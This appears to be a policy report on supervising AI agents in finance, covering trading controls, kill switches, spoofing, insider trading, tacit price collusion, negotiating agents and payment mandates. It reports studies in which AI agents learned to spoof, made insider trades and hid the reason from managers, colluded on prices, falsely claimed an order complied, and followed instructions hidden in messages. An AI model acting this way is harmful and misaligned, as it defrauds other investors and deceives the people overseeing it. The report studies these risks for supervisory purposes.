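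The confusion may grow as banks offer services inside other companies' AI tools. Mills warns that customers may not know whether the bank, the model provider or the platform is responsible. Which?, a British consumer group, points out that protections that depend on how careful a consumer has been may stop making sense if the consumer's own AI agent is acting instead.

### Does mandatory handover cost too much?

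Firms can object that mandatory handover removes the main benefits of service agents, because it needs more staff and may make customers queue for an answer they could have had in two minutes. Klarna's figures suggest that the time savings are real.

The share of savings lost to handovers depends on what triggers them, and narrow triggers can preserve most of the savings. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests a day that would each take an employee ten minutes. If 12% still go to a person and take twice as long because they are difficult, the bank saves 76% of the staff time. If it hands over every customer who meets the FCA's definition of vulnerability, it saves only 41%, even if those requests take no longer than usual.

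The consumer survey suggests that many people would accept some delay when an agent can act for them. Yonder described AI services with increasing autonomy and asked people whether they would use them:

- 36% would use AI that only makes recommendations;
- 30% would use AI that acts but asks permission each time;
- 20% would use AI that acts alone within instructions or goals they had set.

Saving time had the strongest influence on people's willingness to use the first two kinds of AI, but it ranked seventh of eight influences for AI that acts alone. Feeling less stressed and avoiding mistakes mattered most there. When respondents named their top three reasons to use AI for their finances, 22% included being able to opt out or speak to a person at any point, and only 7% included AI being available when they could not reach a person.

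These answers are limited because the survey asked about hypothetical tools for managing money, and people may value speed more when they are waiting on the phone. Among people who use AI, 31% also saw not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person as a benefit. A compulsory conversation could therefore drive away the embarrassed customers whom the rule is meant to protect.

Supervisors could reduce this conflict by separating the check on an action from the conversation with the customer. The agent should always hand over a customer who asks for a person. If a customer seems distressed, it should clearly offer a handover, which the customer may decline. An employee should check the case before any irreversible action, but the customer need not speak to them. The pension provider's employee could confirm that the agent had explained the tax and offered the Pension Wise appointment,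 and contact the customer only if either step was missing.

Supervisors should also require firms to measure how long customers wait after a handover and how many give up. Otherwise a bank could comply by transferring distressed customers to a telephone line that nobody answers for an hour.

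## Trading agents: limits, kill switches and market abuse

Nobody can check every order from a program that sends hundreds a second, so supervisors have required automatic checks on trading programs for more than a decade. Pre-trade controls block an order before it reaches the market, and a kill switch immediately halts one firm's agent or algorithm. Any firm that lets an AI agent trade on its own will have to use these controls, which regulators designed mainly for programs with fixed strategies.

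### The rules for automated trading

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, whether for themselves or for customers. The European Union has similar rules in MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, and in RTS 6, a technical standard that supplies the details. Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

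| Control | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size of each order | Block orders outside set limits, and apparent duplicates | Block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume |
| Total exposure | Block orders that would exceed credit or capital limits for a customer or the whole firm | Set market and credit risk limits and block orders that would exceed them |
| Speed and repetition | No specific limit | Cap the number of messages, and stop a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
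| Testing | Part of the general duty to manage risk | Test before first use and after every material change |
| Annual review | The chief executive certifies that the controls comply | The risk function assesses compliance and senior management approves the result |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned by name | The firm must be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |

Suppose an agent is trying to buy 50,000 shares that last traded at £10. A price limit might reject any bid above £10.50, and a volume limit might reject any order for more than 20,000 shares. As with split payments, the agent could stay within the volume limit by placing 100 orders for 500 shares each. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore says firms should apply the limits to the original order as well as to the smaller orders. Firms should also add up the smaller orders,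 so that a program stuck in a loop cannot buy more than the original order allowed.

ESMA published this briefing in February to help national authorities supervise more consistently. It does not bind firms. It distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader that an order is close to a limit. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones.

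A sudden fall in Nordic share prices in May 2022 prompted the briefing and showed why a warning is not enough. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up without having to read all of its warnings, and the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

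### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a mistake in a software update nearly destroyed it.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in the program that sent its orders to exchanges, but left the code on its servers |
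| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installed new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | A Knight system began sending staff e-mails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before trading opened, and nobody acted on them |
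| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened. Customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept buying and selling after the orders were complete |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff searched for the fault while the system traded. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders. It had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders |

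Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

An exposure limit that automatically blocked new orders would have stopped the buildup of unwanted shares at Knight almost at once. The shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached $2 million in about a second.

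Other controls could have helped. A second technician might have noticed the missed server, and a program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have found the duplicates. But a check on software installation catches only installation errors, whereas an exposure limit works even if nobody foresaw the fault. A kill switch would have worked more slowly because someone would have had to decide to use it. Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to repair the system while it was still trading.

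The Market Access Rule was already in force. In its compliance review, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

A 2024 review by ESMA and national authorities found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. A 2025 FCA review of British trading firms found significant variation in their compliance with RTS 6, according to the law firm CMS.

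### Which controls still work for an agent

The European rules cover a trading agent that determines the timing, price, size or any other part of an order except where to send it. ESMA says this is true even if a person must authorise every order, so an approval step does not exempt a firm from RTS 6. An agent that only suggests investments to a trader is outside the rules if no algorithm executes the trade. If its suggestions feed into an ordinary trading algorithm, ESMA wants the firm to consider their risks when it sets its pre-trade limits.

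Limits on price, size and exposure suit agents well because they apply to the order, whatever reasoning produced it. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market. Language models received $100,000 and the trading rules, and a separate program checked each order. The program rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Most of the rejected orders broke a market rule, and the others failed for reasons such as a lack of cash.

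In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a stock had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules. A firm that relied on the model's explanation would have let the order through.

These percentages are weak evidence about real markets, because the researchers added large price jumps to trigger the rules and left some account details out of the instructions. With fuller details, 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Fable's were still rejected in the comparable runs. Luo and colleagues also asked models to judge whether recorded orders were acceptable. Claude Fable accepted more of the forbidden orders when it also saw the trading model's reasons, though it made this error less often when told to check the rules explicitly. A monitor should therefore check the order and the account before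 it reads the agent's explanation.

Soft blocks work less well for agents than for human traders. ESMA recommends making traders actively dismiss a warning, for example by typing the order again. That makes a person pause, but an agent can resubmit the order in milliseconds. For an agent, a soft block should hold the order until an employee decides whether to release it, or the firm should replace it with a hard block.

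ESMA allows a firm to omit limits on repeated trading, with a written justification, if its strategies do not involve preset repetition. An agent has no preset repetition, but it can still get stuck repeating a step. Firms should therefore keep the limit and count similar actions toward it, even when the agent gives a new reason each time.

### When a changed agent needs a new test

RTS 6 requires a firm to retest an algorithm after a material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new decision logic, different order types, new instruments or exchanges, changed risk limits, a new supplier and retraining. The firm must approve and record each material change, and record when it was made.

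An agent can make such a change itself, for example by reviewing its results every evening and rewriting the notes that guide its trading the next day. ESMA's definition would cover the new notes because the agent may then trade quite differently. It would also cover an update to the supplier's model if the update might affect trading.

Requiring a full test every time an agent rewrites its strategy would remove much of the reason for using one. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, identify the ability to adapt to changing markets as a main difference between agents and classical trading algorithms. But if the agent's own rewrites never count as material changes, the firm could end up trading on a strategy nobody has tested.

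One solution is to test a range of behaviour in advance. The firm could set limits on which instruments the agent trades, its share of market volume, how long it holds positions and how often it cancels orders. It would test the agent near those limits and enforce them through controls outside the agent. The agent could then adapt within the limits, with each change recorded, but would need a new test before going beyond them. This also deals with the portfolio manager's agent that might buy futures when told to sell shares, because the firm would either test it with futures or block its access to them.

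The firm also has to compare the agent with the last version it tested, because small changes can add up. If an agent accounts for 5% of trading in a stock and adds one percentage point a week, its share more than triples to 17% after 12 weeks, though no single weekly change looks important. ESMA warns about this kind of accumulation.

Limits of this kind can miss a harmful strategy made up of ordinary actions. The firm should therefore run each evening's new notes through an automatic test before the market opens. The test needs simulated traders who react to the agent's orders, because prices in replayed market data do not. An agent that rewrites its strategy every few minutes leaves no time for such a test, so a supervisor could reasonably require firms to freeze the strategy during trading hours.

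### What happens to open positions after a halt

A draft of *RTS 6* (2015) describes the European kill switch as a way to withdraw all or some of a firm's orders when necessary. The switch cancels unfilled orders but does not sell what the firm has already bought. When Knight stopped trading, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

Suppose an agent buys £10 million of shares and plans to sell futures to protect against a fall in the market. An employee halts the agent after the purchase but before the futures sale. If the market then falls by 3%, the firm loses about £300,000 that the futures would have covered. A halt can also cancel protective orders already in the market, such as an instruction to sell if the price drops below £9.

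If selling a £10 million holding immediately pushes down the average price by 1%, the firm loses £100,000 for certain to avoid a loss that might never happen. The sale may also push down the price for other investors. Selling is therefore a poor default for large holdings, though it is also a poor default to do nothing when a trade is half finished.

Before a firm uses a trading agent, it should decide what happens after a halt for each strategy. A sensible default would be to cancel orders that could increase the firm's risk and keep those that protect existing positions. The system would then accept new orders only if they reduce exposure and come from a named trader who was not relying on the halted agent. That trader needs authority to act and an up-to-date list of positions and the agent's unfinished steps. In a serious malfunction, the firm may have to cancel the protective orders too,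 because it can no longer trust any of the agent's orders.

Like a payment limit, the halt must take effect outside the agent, in the system that sends orders to the exchange. Agents that the halted agent started may keep running, so the firm should block its login and theirs, and require an employee to restore access. The firm should block these logins before looking for the cause, which Knight did not do.

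Some problems call for only a partial halt. ESMA describes responses that range from stopping an algorithm in one instrument or market to withdrawing the whole firm from trading. Employees may act sooner if they can stop part of the firm's trading, because someone who can only stop everything has a strong reason to wait. When firms test their kill switches, they should halt the agent halfway through a trade to see whether the trader can take over.

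### Spoofing and the problem of intent

An agent can stay within every limit and still manipulate the market. In spoofing, a trader places orders to create a false impression of supply or demand and cancels them before anyone can trade with them. Suppose a trader owns 10,000 shares worth £10 each and places bids for another 200,000 at slightly lower prices. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their own bids to £10.04. The trader sells the 10,000 shares to them for an extra £400 and cancels the large bids.

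Placing and cancelling bids are both legal, and honest traders who offer to buy and sell all day cancel most of their orders as prices change. American law on futures and other derivatives therefore defines spoofing by its purpose, as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the trade happens. Guidance from the US futures regulator adds that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) points out that an agent that learned to spoof by accident might not break this law.

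Cases about shares have a similar problem. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that many American legal theories of fraud and manipulation require scienter, a guilty state of mind, which is harder to analyse when no individual formed the intent. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, the lawyer Joe Hall writes that manipulation law has always assumed that someone means to mislead the market.

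### Agents that learned to spoof

Byrd tested whether a trading agent would learn to spoof without being told to. The agent used reinforcement learning, which means it tried different actions and repeated those that earned the highest reward. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each request to the exchange. It traded against about 1,000 simulated traders, ten of whom predicted prices from other traders' unfilled orders.

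Byrd first wrote a program that spoofed on purpose and used its orders to train a detector. The detector scores each sequence of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). Byrd then compared several strategies.

| Strategy | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Written to trade honestly | $517 | 0.000 |
| Written to spoof | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning agent that could not cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 |
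| Learning agent with all actions available | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Same agent, with lower rewards for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Same agent, with spoofing actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted agent learned to spoof by itself and earned more than the strategy written to spoof. It needed no concept of deception, because placing and cancelling bids led to higher profits. However, it had only a handful of possible actions, which included everything that spoofing requires. The experiment therefore gives a clear reason to expect spoofing from agents rewarded only for profit, but does not show how often it would happen in a real market with more choices and more cautious traders.

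To discourage spoofing, Byrd multiplied the agent's profit on a trade by one minus the spoofing score. A trade that earned $1,000 with a score of 0.9 would count as $100. The other method did not change the reward but made the agent less likely to choose an action that would raise the spoofing score.

Both methods cut the score by about 90%, which is partly to be expected because the same detector guided and scored the agent. More worryingly, the guided agents still earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not cancel orders, and the traders who watched unfilled orders still lost far more than they did against an honest strategy. The agents may have found a legitimate advantage, or a form of manipulation that the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can prevent only behaviour that the detector recognises.

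*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes another simulation, in which a program learned to disguise spoofing as ordinary market making. When researchers trained it against a detector that was also improving, it eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. The paper proposes detectors at several levels: one beside each agent, one that combines orders from the whole firm, and one that a regulator would run across firms. The firm-wide detector could catch one agent placing misleading bids while another sells the shares. Kurshan and colleagues have not tested the full system.

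In the *ReguSim* study, language models were worse at spotting manipulation than a conventional detector trained on the same kind of evidence. Their scores also fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when traders' names that hinted at their roles were replaced with neutral ones. A bank should remove such hints when it tests its own monitor, because they won't be there to help it identify real manipulators.

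### Trading on inside information

A language model may also trade illegally on inside information. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to improve its results. It received a tip about a secret merger and was told that management disapproved of insider trading. It often bought the shares anyway and hid the real reason from its manager.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that this did not show the model's own intent to deceive, because the experiment supplied its role and goal. Changing the instructions also greatly changed how often the model made the trade. The criticism matters for theories about AI deception but does little to reduce a bank's concern, because the bank will also give its agent a role, a profit target and some pressure to meet it.

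In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario with seven models that anyone can download and run. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and applied several kinds of pressure. Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs, and teams of three did so in 68.2%. In 62.2% of all runs, the teams made the illegal trade, hid the reason and kept hiding it when the manager asked directly.

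The comparison may exaggerate the effect of teamwork, since one agent in each team was assigned to pass on private market signals as well as public ones. The models are also much weaker than today's best. Training on general examples of honesty, with no trading in them, cut the share of runs in which teams traded illegally from 68% to 37%. A further stage of training reduced the share of runs with persistent deception to 15%, which is a large improvement but still more than any bank would accept from a trader.

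Banks already control the use of inside information by keeping employees who know about a merger apart from those who trade, and by maintaining a list of companies whose shares the traders may not buy or sell. The same controls work for agents if the trading agent cannot search the merger team's files and the order system blocks trades in every company on the list. A bank that gives one agent access to all its e-mail removes the separation between the merger team and the traders.

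Such access could also weaken the bank's legal defence. Under an SEC rule, a firm can defend itself by showing that the individual who made the investment decision did not know the inside information, and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent misuse of such information. If an agent read the information and made the decision, there may be no such individual.

### Who is liable when nobody intended the abuse

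One answer is to infer intent from the firm's conduct. If managers saw an agent spoofing in tests and used it anyway because it was profitable, a court could reasonably conclude that they intended the spoofing. Courts already infer intent from how people design software. In 2015, an American jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after a programmer described building software for him that cancelled large orders before others could trade with them.

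The objection is that this approach rewards ignorance. A firm that never tests its agent has no incriminating results, and its managers can honestly say they did not know. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) predicts that prosecutors may struggle to convict people or companies for an agent's misconduct and may turn to civil law instead.

Authorities could instead punish the failure to supervise. The SEC had to show only that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that the firm meant to disrupt the market. European firms must likewise have effective controls to ensure that their trading systems cannot be used for market abuse. Such rules give firms a reason to test their agents, and examiners can ask for the results. Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require a set of detectors for unwanted behaviour.

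A firm with reasonable controls may still have an agent that finds a new way to manipulate prices. If failure to supervise is the only offence, the firm has committed no offence and keeps the profit, while the traders the agent misled bear the loss. The penalty may also be small compared with the damage, as when Knight was fined less than 3% of what it lost.

The third possibility is to judge trading by its effect on the market. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a version of which Britain has kept, comes close to this. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Regulators can impose fines without proving intent, although EU criminal law on market manipulation generally requires intent. An agent that spoofs by accident can therefore break the European rule even if it does not break the American rule on futures.

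A test based on effect can also catch honest mistakes and ordinary large trades. Knight moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10% and gave false signals about demand, but it was not trying to manipulate the market. If every misleading effect led to a heavy penalty, firms might stop offering to trade in volatile markets, when investors most need them. It can also be hard to separate the effect of one agent's orders from other causes of a price move.

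These approaches suit different purposes. An agent's effect on the market is a good reason to stop it and make the firm give up its profit, since neither step requires anyone to be guilty. Fines should depend mainly on whether the firm tested and monitored the agent properly. Prison sentences should still require proof that a person intended the abuse. Firms then couldn't keep the profits of manipulation by avoiding knowledge of it, and employees wouldn't go to prison for a strategy that nobody foresaw.

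### Agents that customers connect themselves

In early 2026, brokers began letting customers connect their own AI agents to their trading accounts. Robinhood, an American broker, said customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and what the agents do (Adoni, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, 2026). On 23 June, eight Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC what protections exist and whether current law is sufficient (Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities*, 2026).

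A customer who tells an agent to "make as much as you can" may never have heard of spoofing, and has no compliance department to test the agent for it. But the Market Access Rule covers customers' orders, so the broker must block any orders that exceed its limits and must have controls for legal compliance. European brokers that give clients direct electronic access to a market must also apply their own pre-trade controls, whatever controls the client has.

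The broker is the only party that sees all its customers' orders. If 500 customers download the same agent and it learns to place and cancel misleading bids, a broker that checks accounts one at a time could miss the pattern, because each account may look too small to matter. The broker should therefore record which agent each customer uses and review all orders from the same agent together.

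## Rules for agents that deal with one another

A broker can review the orders of all the agents its customers connect, but it cannot see how those agents affect agents at other firms. Agents from different firms can deal with one another in three ways. Two trading agents may react to each other through the market price without ever exchanging a message. A customer's agent may negotiate with a bank's agent, for example over the interest on savings. An agent may also pay someone or sign a contract for its principal, the person or firm it acts for.

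Agents that interact only through prices may learn to keep those prices high at customers' expense. An agent that negotiates may mislead the other side's agent or accept a bad offer from it. When an agent makes a payment or signs a contract, the other side has to know whether the agent's principal authorized it.

### How prices can stay high without an agreement

In tacit collusion, firms hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Suppose two banks exchange currency for customers, and each sets its fee every morning. If both charge a high fee, each earns a profit of 10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it wins most of the customers and earns 15 that day. The other bank cuts its fee the next morning, and from then on each earns only 6.

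Undercutting gains a bank 5 today and costs it 4 on every later day, so the choice depends on how much weight the bank gives to future profit. If the weight is w, a profit of 1 tomorrow is worth w today, and a profit of 1 the day after is worth w². Call the daily profit from undercutting D, from colluding C and from competing N. Keeping the high fee for good is worth C / (1 − w), while undercutting is worth D + wN / (1 − w). Collusion holds if keeping the fee is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

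w ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

Here the right-hand side is (15 − 10) / (15 − 6), or about 0.56. At a weight of 0.6, keeping the high fee is worth 25 and undercutting is worth 24. At 0.5, keeping the high fee is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 21, so the bank undercuts.

Any real bank values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so the condition is easy to meet. But meeting it only makes collusion possible, because competing every day is also stable. Something still has to lead the banks to the high fee.

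The calculation also assumes that a bank notices a price cut immediately. If noticing takes three days, the undercutter earns 15 on each of those days and the required weight rises to 0.82. Adding competitors also raises the required weight. With four banks, each might earn 5 from colluding and 3 from competing, while an undercutter still earned 15. The required weight would then be 0.83.

### Trading agents that learned to hold back

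A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price wants to buy, but buying pushes the price up. Two such traders would both earn more if each bought less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs would learn this restraint by themselves.

In a simulated market, two programs had access to the true value of each asset and traded against investors who did not, some of whom traded at random. The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. They chose from 15 order sizes, retained only the previous round's price and value, and could not communicate.

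When there was little random trading, the programs closed about 75% of the gap between competitive profits and those of a perfect cartel, which made their profits about 10% higher than under competition. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a single round. In the next round both programs traded aggressively and lost money, and then they gradually returned to holding back. Like the banks' fee cuts, this response makes it unprofitable to be the first to compete. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

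With a lot of random trading, the programs also earned extra profits, but neither reacted when the other departed from what both had been doing. Instead, both had mistakenly learned to trade too cautiously. A program that places a large order just as random traders move the price against it loses heavily and may never try another, so the mistaken lesson can last. If it gets lucky with a large order, it repeats the order and soon learns what such orders really earn.

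Both kinds of collusion harm other investors, because prices reflect less information and the market becomes less liquid. But a supervisor that delayed the publication of prices could disrupt only the kind that depends on watching them.

### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, but the instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a machine. The agents could not exchange messages.

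The researchers ran 21 trials of 300 rounds with each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets. One set, which stressed profit again and did not mention that lower prices sell more, led to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 they repeated this version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

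The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices, so the notes influenced its behaviour. But telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed the average price (1.685, against 1.689 without the instruction). Under the repeated-game condition, less patience should make collusion harder, so the condition may be a poor guide to how language models behave.

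Small changes in the wording of agents' instructions also affected auction results. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, at the seller's expense, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often made 0.6%. A supervisor who read both instructions would probably not find either suspicious.

High prices alone do not prove that agents are colluding. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price or trade more aggressively for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Only one of nine pricing agents given instructions but no special training punished a price cut. Several set high prices by a crude rule, such as sticking to certain numbers, and kept following it when the researchers changed the currency unit. In trading,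 GPT-5.5 stayed close to the competitive level.

GPT-5.2 matched its rival's price cuts almost exactly in Fish and colleagues' market, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

The remedy for high prices depends on their cause. If an agent keeps its price high whatever its rival does, a new competitor can undercut it and take its customers, but if agents punish price cuts, a competitor has much less to gain from undercutting them.

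Replacing a colluding agent may not help either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small pilot in which GPT-6-Luna set prices in five two-firm markets, and collusion formed in three. When the researchers replaced one firm's agent with a new one, prices rose above the collusive range in 21 of 30 rounds. The new agents started near the highest price the instructions allowed.

Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language models choosing how much of several goods to sell divided the goods between them. Similarly, two banks' agents might each come to quote good prices only in bonds where the other does not.

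### How far these results apply to real markets

Sceptics can point to the long training time of some programs, but newer methods are faster. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy, or about 230 days to 1,600 years at one round a second. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that programs could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds, or about 14 hours at the same speed, though a single round of undercutting was unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. Language models needed only 300 rounds and no extra training.

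Trading firms can also train their programs in simulated markets, where a billion rounds may take hours. But a firm's simulator does not contain its competitor's real agent, and Tran and Yu's results suggest that the training opponent strongly affects how an agent learns to price. A small language model trained against copies of itself learned to charge roughly competitive prices. The same model learned to keep prices high when its opponent copied its last price. When its opponent kept undercutting, in four of nine training runs it learned to match large cuts well enough to make them unprofitable. Examiners should therefore ask which opponents a firm used to train its agent.

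Another objection is that most experiments have only two firms, while hundreds may trade a popular share. Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakened as they added traders. Differences between firms may weaken it too, since in theory the least patient firm has the strongest reason to undercut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) therefore models sellers who differ in patience and in access to data.

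Many financial markets have only a few dealers, and having more dealers does not guarantee competition. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, even though some of the shares had dozens of dealers. But these dealers were people who could telephone one another, so the case is weak evidence about agents that cannot communicate.

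The experiments are also much simpler than real markets. Demand is usually stable, no new firm enters, and the agents have one task. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many complexities, though their main result held when demand changed randomly and when the firms differed. Language models may also simply be poor traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models moved towards the competitive price less reliably than markets of people.

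The best evidence on tacit collusion by software outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found in 2024 that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. No comparable study of AI agents in finance exists, so supervisors have good reason to look for tacit collusion but not to assume it is common.

The columnist Aaron Brown rejects the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This is a fair point about the law, because competition law mostly punishes agreements, but customers pay the same high price either way. In Britain, the FCA can avoid the argument by referring a market to the Competition and Markets Authority, which can order changes to the market without proving that anyone broke the law.

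### Agents that negotiate

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. Agents built on leading models found nearly the best deals available when the search gave them good options, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. Some models sent their payments to dishonest businesses that hid instructions in their messages.

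If savings agents behave the same way, a bank could win deposits by answering faster instead of paying more interest. A supervisor could prevent this by requiring a customer's agent to collect offers for a fixed time, such as an hour, before comparing them.

The quality of an agent affects the price it negotiates. Zhu, Sun and colleagues had agents haggle over consumer products in 2025 and found that stronger models got better deals. Some agents exceeded their budgets or agreed to prices that lost their principals money. Anthropic tested this with real goods by having agents trade for 69 of its employees, and the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Employees with the stronger model did better, but those with the weaker one did not notice their disadvantage. A bank with an expensive agent could have the same advantage over customers with free ones, and few customers would complain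 because they would not notice it.

Competitors' agents collude more when they can communicate directly, as sellers' agents did in experiments reported in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Fish and colleagues point to a test by Andon Labs in which models running rival vending-machine businesses messaged one another to fix prices.

### How an agent proves that it may pay

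A bank that receives a payment request from a customer's agent needs evidence of a mandate, a record of what the customer has allowed the agent to do. Suppose a customer tells her agent to move up to £5,000 into an account that pays at least 4% and allows withdrawals at any time, and to do it by 30 June. Under a typical design, this works as follows:

1. The agent's software turns her instruction into a structured record that names the agent, the purpose, the limits and the expiry date.
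2. She approves the record on her phone, which signs it with a secret digital key.
3. The agent finds an account and sends the signed mandate to her bank with the payment request.
4. The bank uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed even one digit of the mandate, the check fails.
5. The bank compares the payment with the limits, and then pays or refuses.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, follows this approach. If the customer is present, she signs the final purchase. If she will be away, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance with her conditions, and the agent may buy something that meets them. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

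Other protocols solve different parts of the problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check that Visa has approved the agent visiting its website. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. With x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed payment in digital currency. The signature proves that the payment is valid but not that the agent's principal wanted it.

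A valid signature is only one of the checks the bank needs.

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The customer's signature matches the mandate | A forged or altered mandate |
| The agent proves that it is the one named | Another agent using a stolen mandate |
| The payee, amount, purpose and date fit the limits | A payment the customer did not allow |
| Earlier payments plus this one stay within the total | Several small payments that together exceed the limit |
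| The customer has not cancelled the mandate | An agent that continues after losing permission |

Checking earlier payments is difficult if the customer has several banks. Her agent could show the £5,000 mandate to three of them, and each would see only its own payment, so £15,000 could leave her accounts. Either the mandate must name a single paying bank, or the banks need a shared record of what the agent has spent.

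*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes chains in which an agent depends on outside data, a digital wallet and other agents, and argues that every important step has to stay within the principal's mandate. A mandate should therefore specify whether the agent may pass on its authority. If it may, each further agent should receive the same limits or tighter ones.

### What Britain still lacks

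Mills lists six foundations for agentic finance: data, identity, authorisation and delegation, payments, rules on liability, and supervision and audit. Britain has parts of most of them, but they do not yet fit together. In open banking, which lets customers share account data and start payments through other companies, the customer must click "approve". Mills notes that this step does not suit an agent that may act days or weeks later, at several firms.

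Britain also has no official definition of an agent's identity and no register of the companies that operate agents. A bank cannot tell whether an unknown agent making a request is genuine. Breeden warned that companies are building separate systems, and Mills found that the systems for checking agents do not work with one another. An agent may therefore still have permission on one platform after a customer cancels it on another.

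Mills suggests that the FCA consider leading work on a common framework. The review's preferred route is to develop standards for agents as part of open finance, which would extend open banking to products such as pensions and insurance. The standards would cover many kinds of product, but firms may adopt agents before the standards are ready. The FCA could also write a separate protocol for trusted agents, before or alongside the work on open finance.

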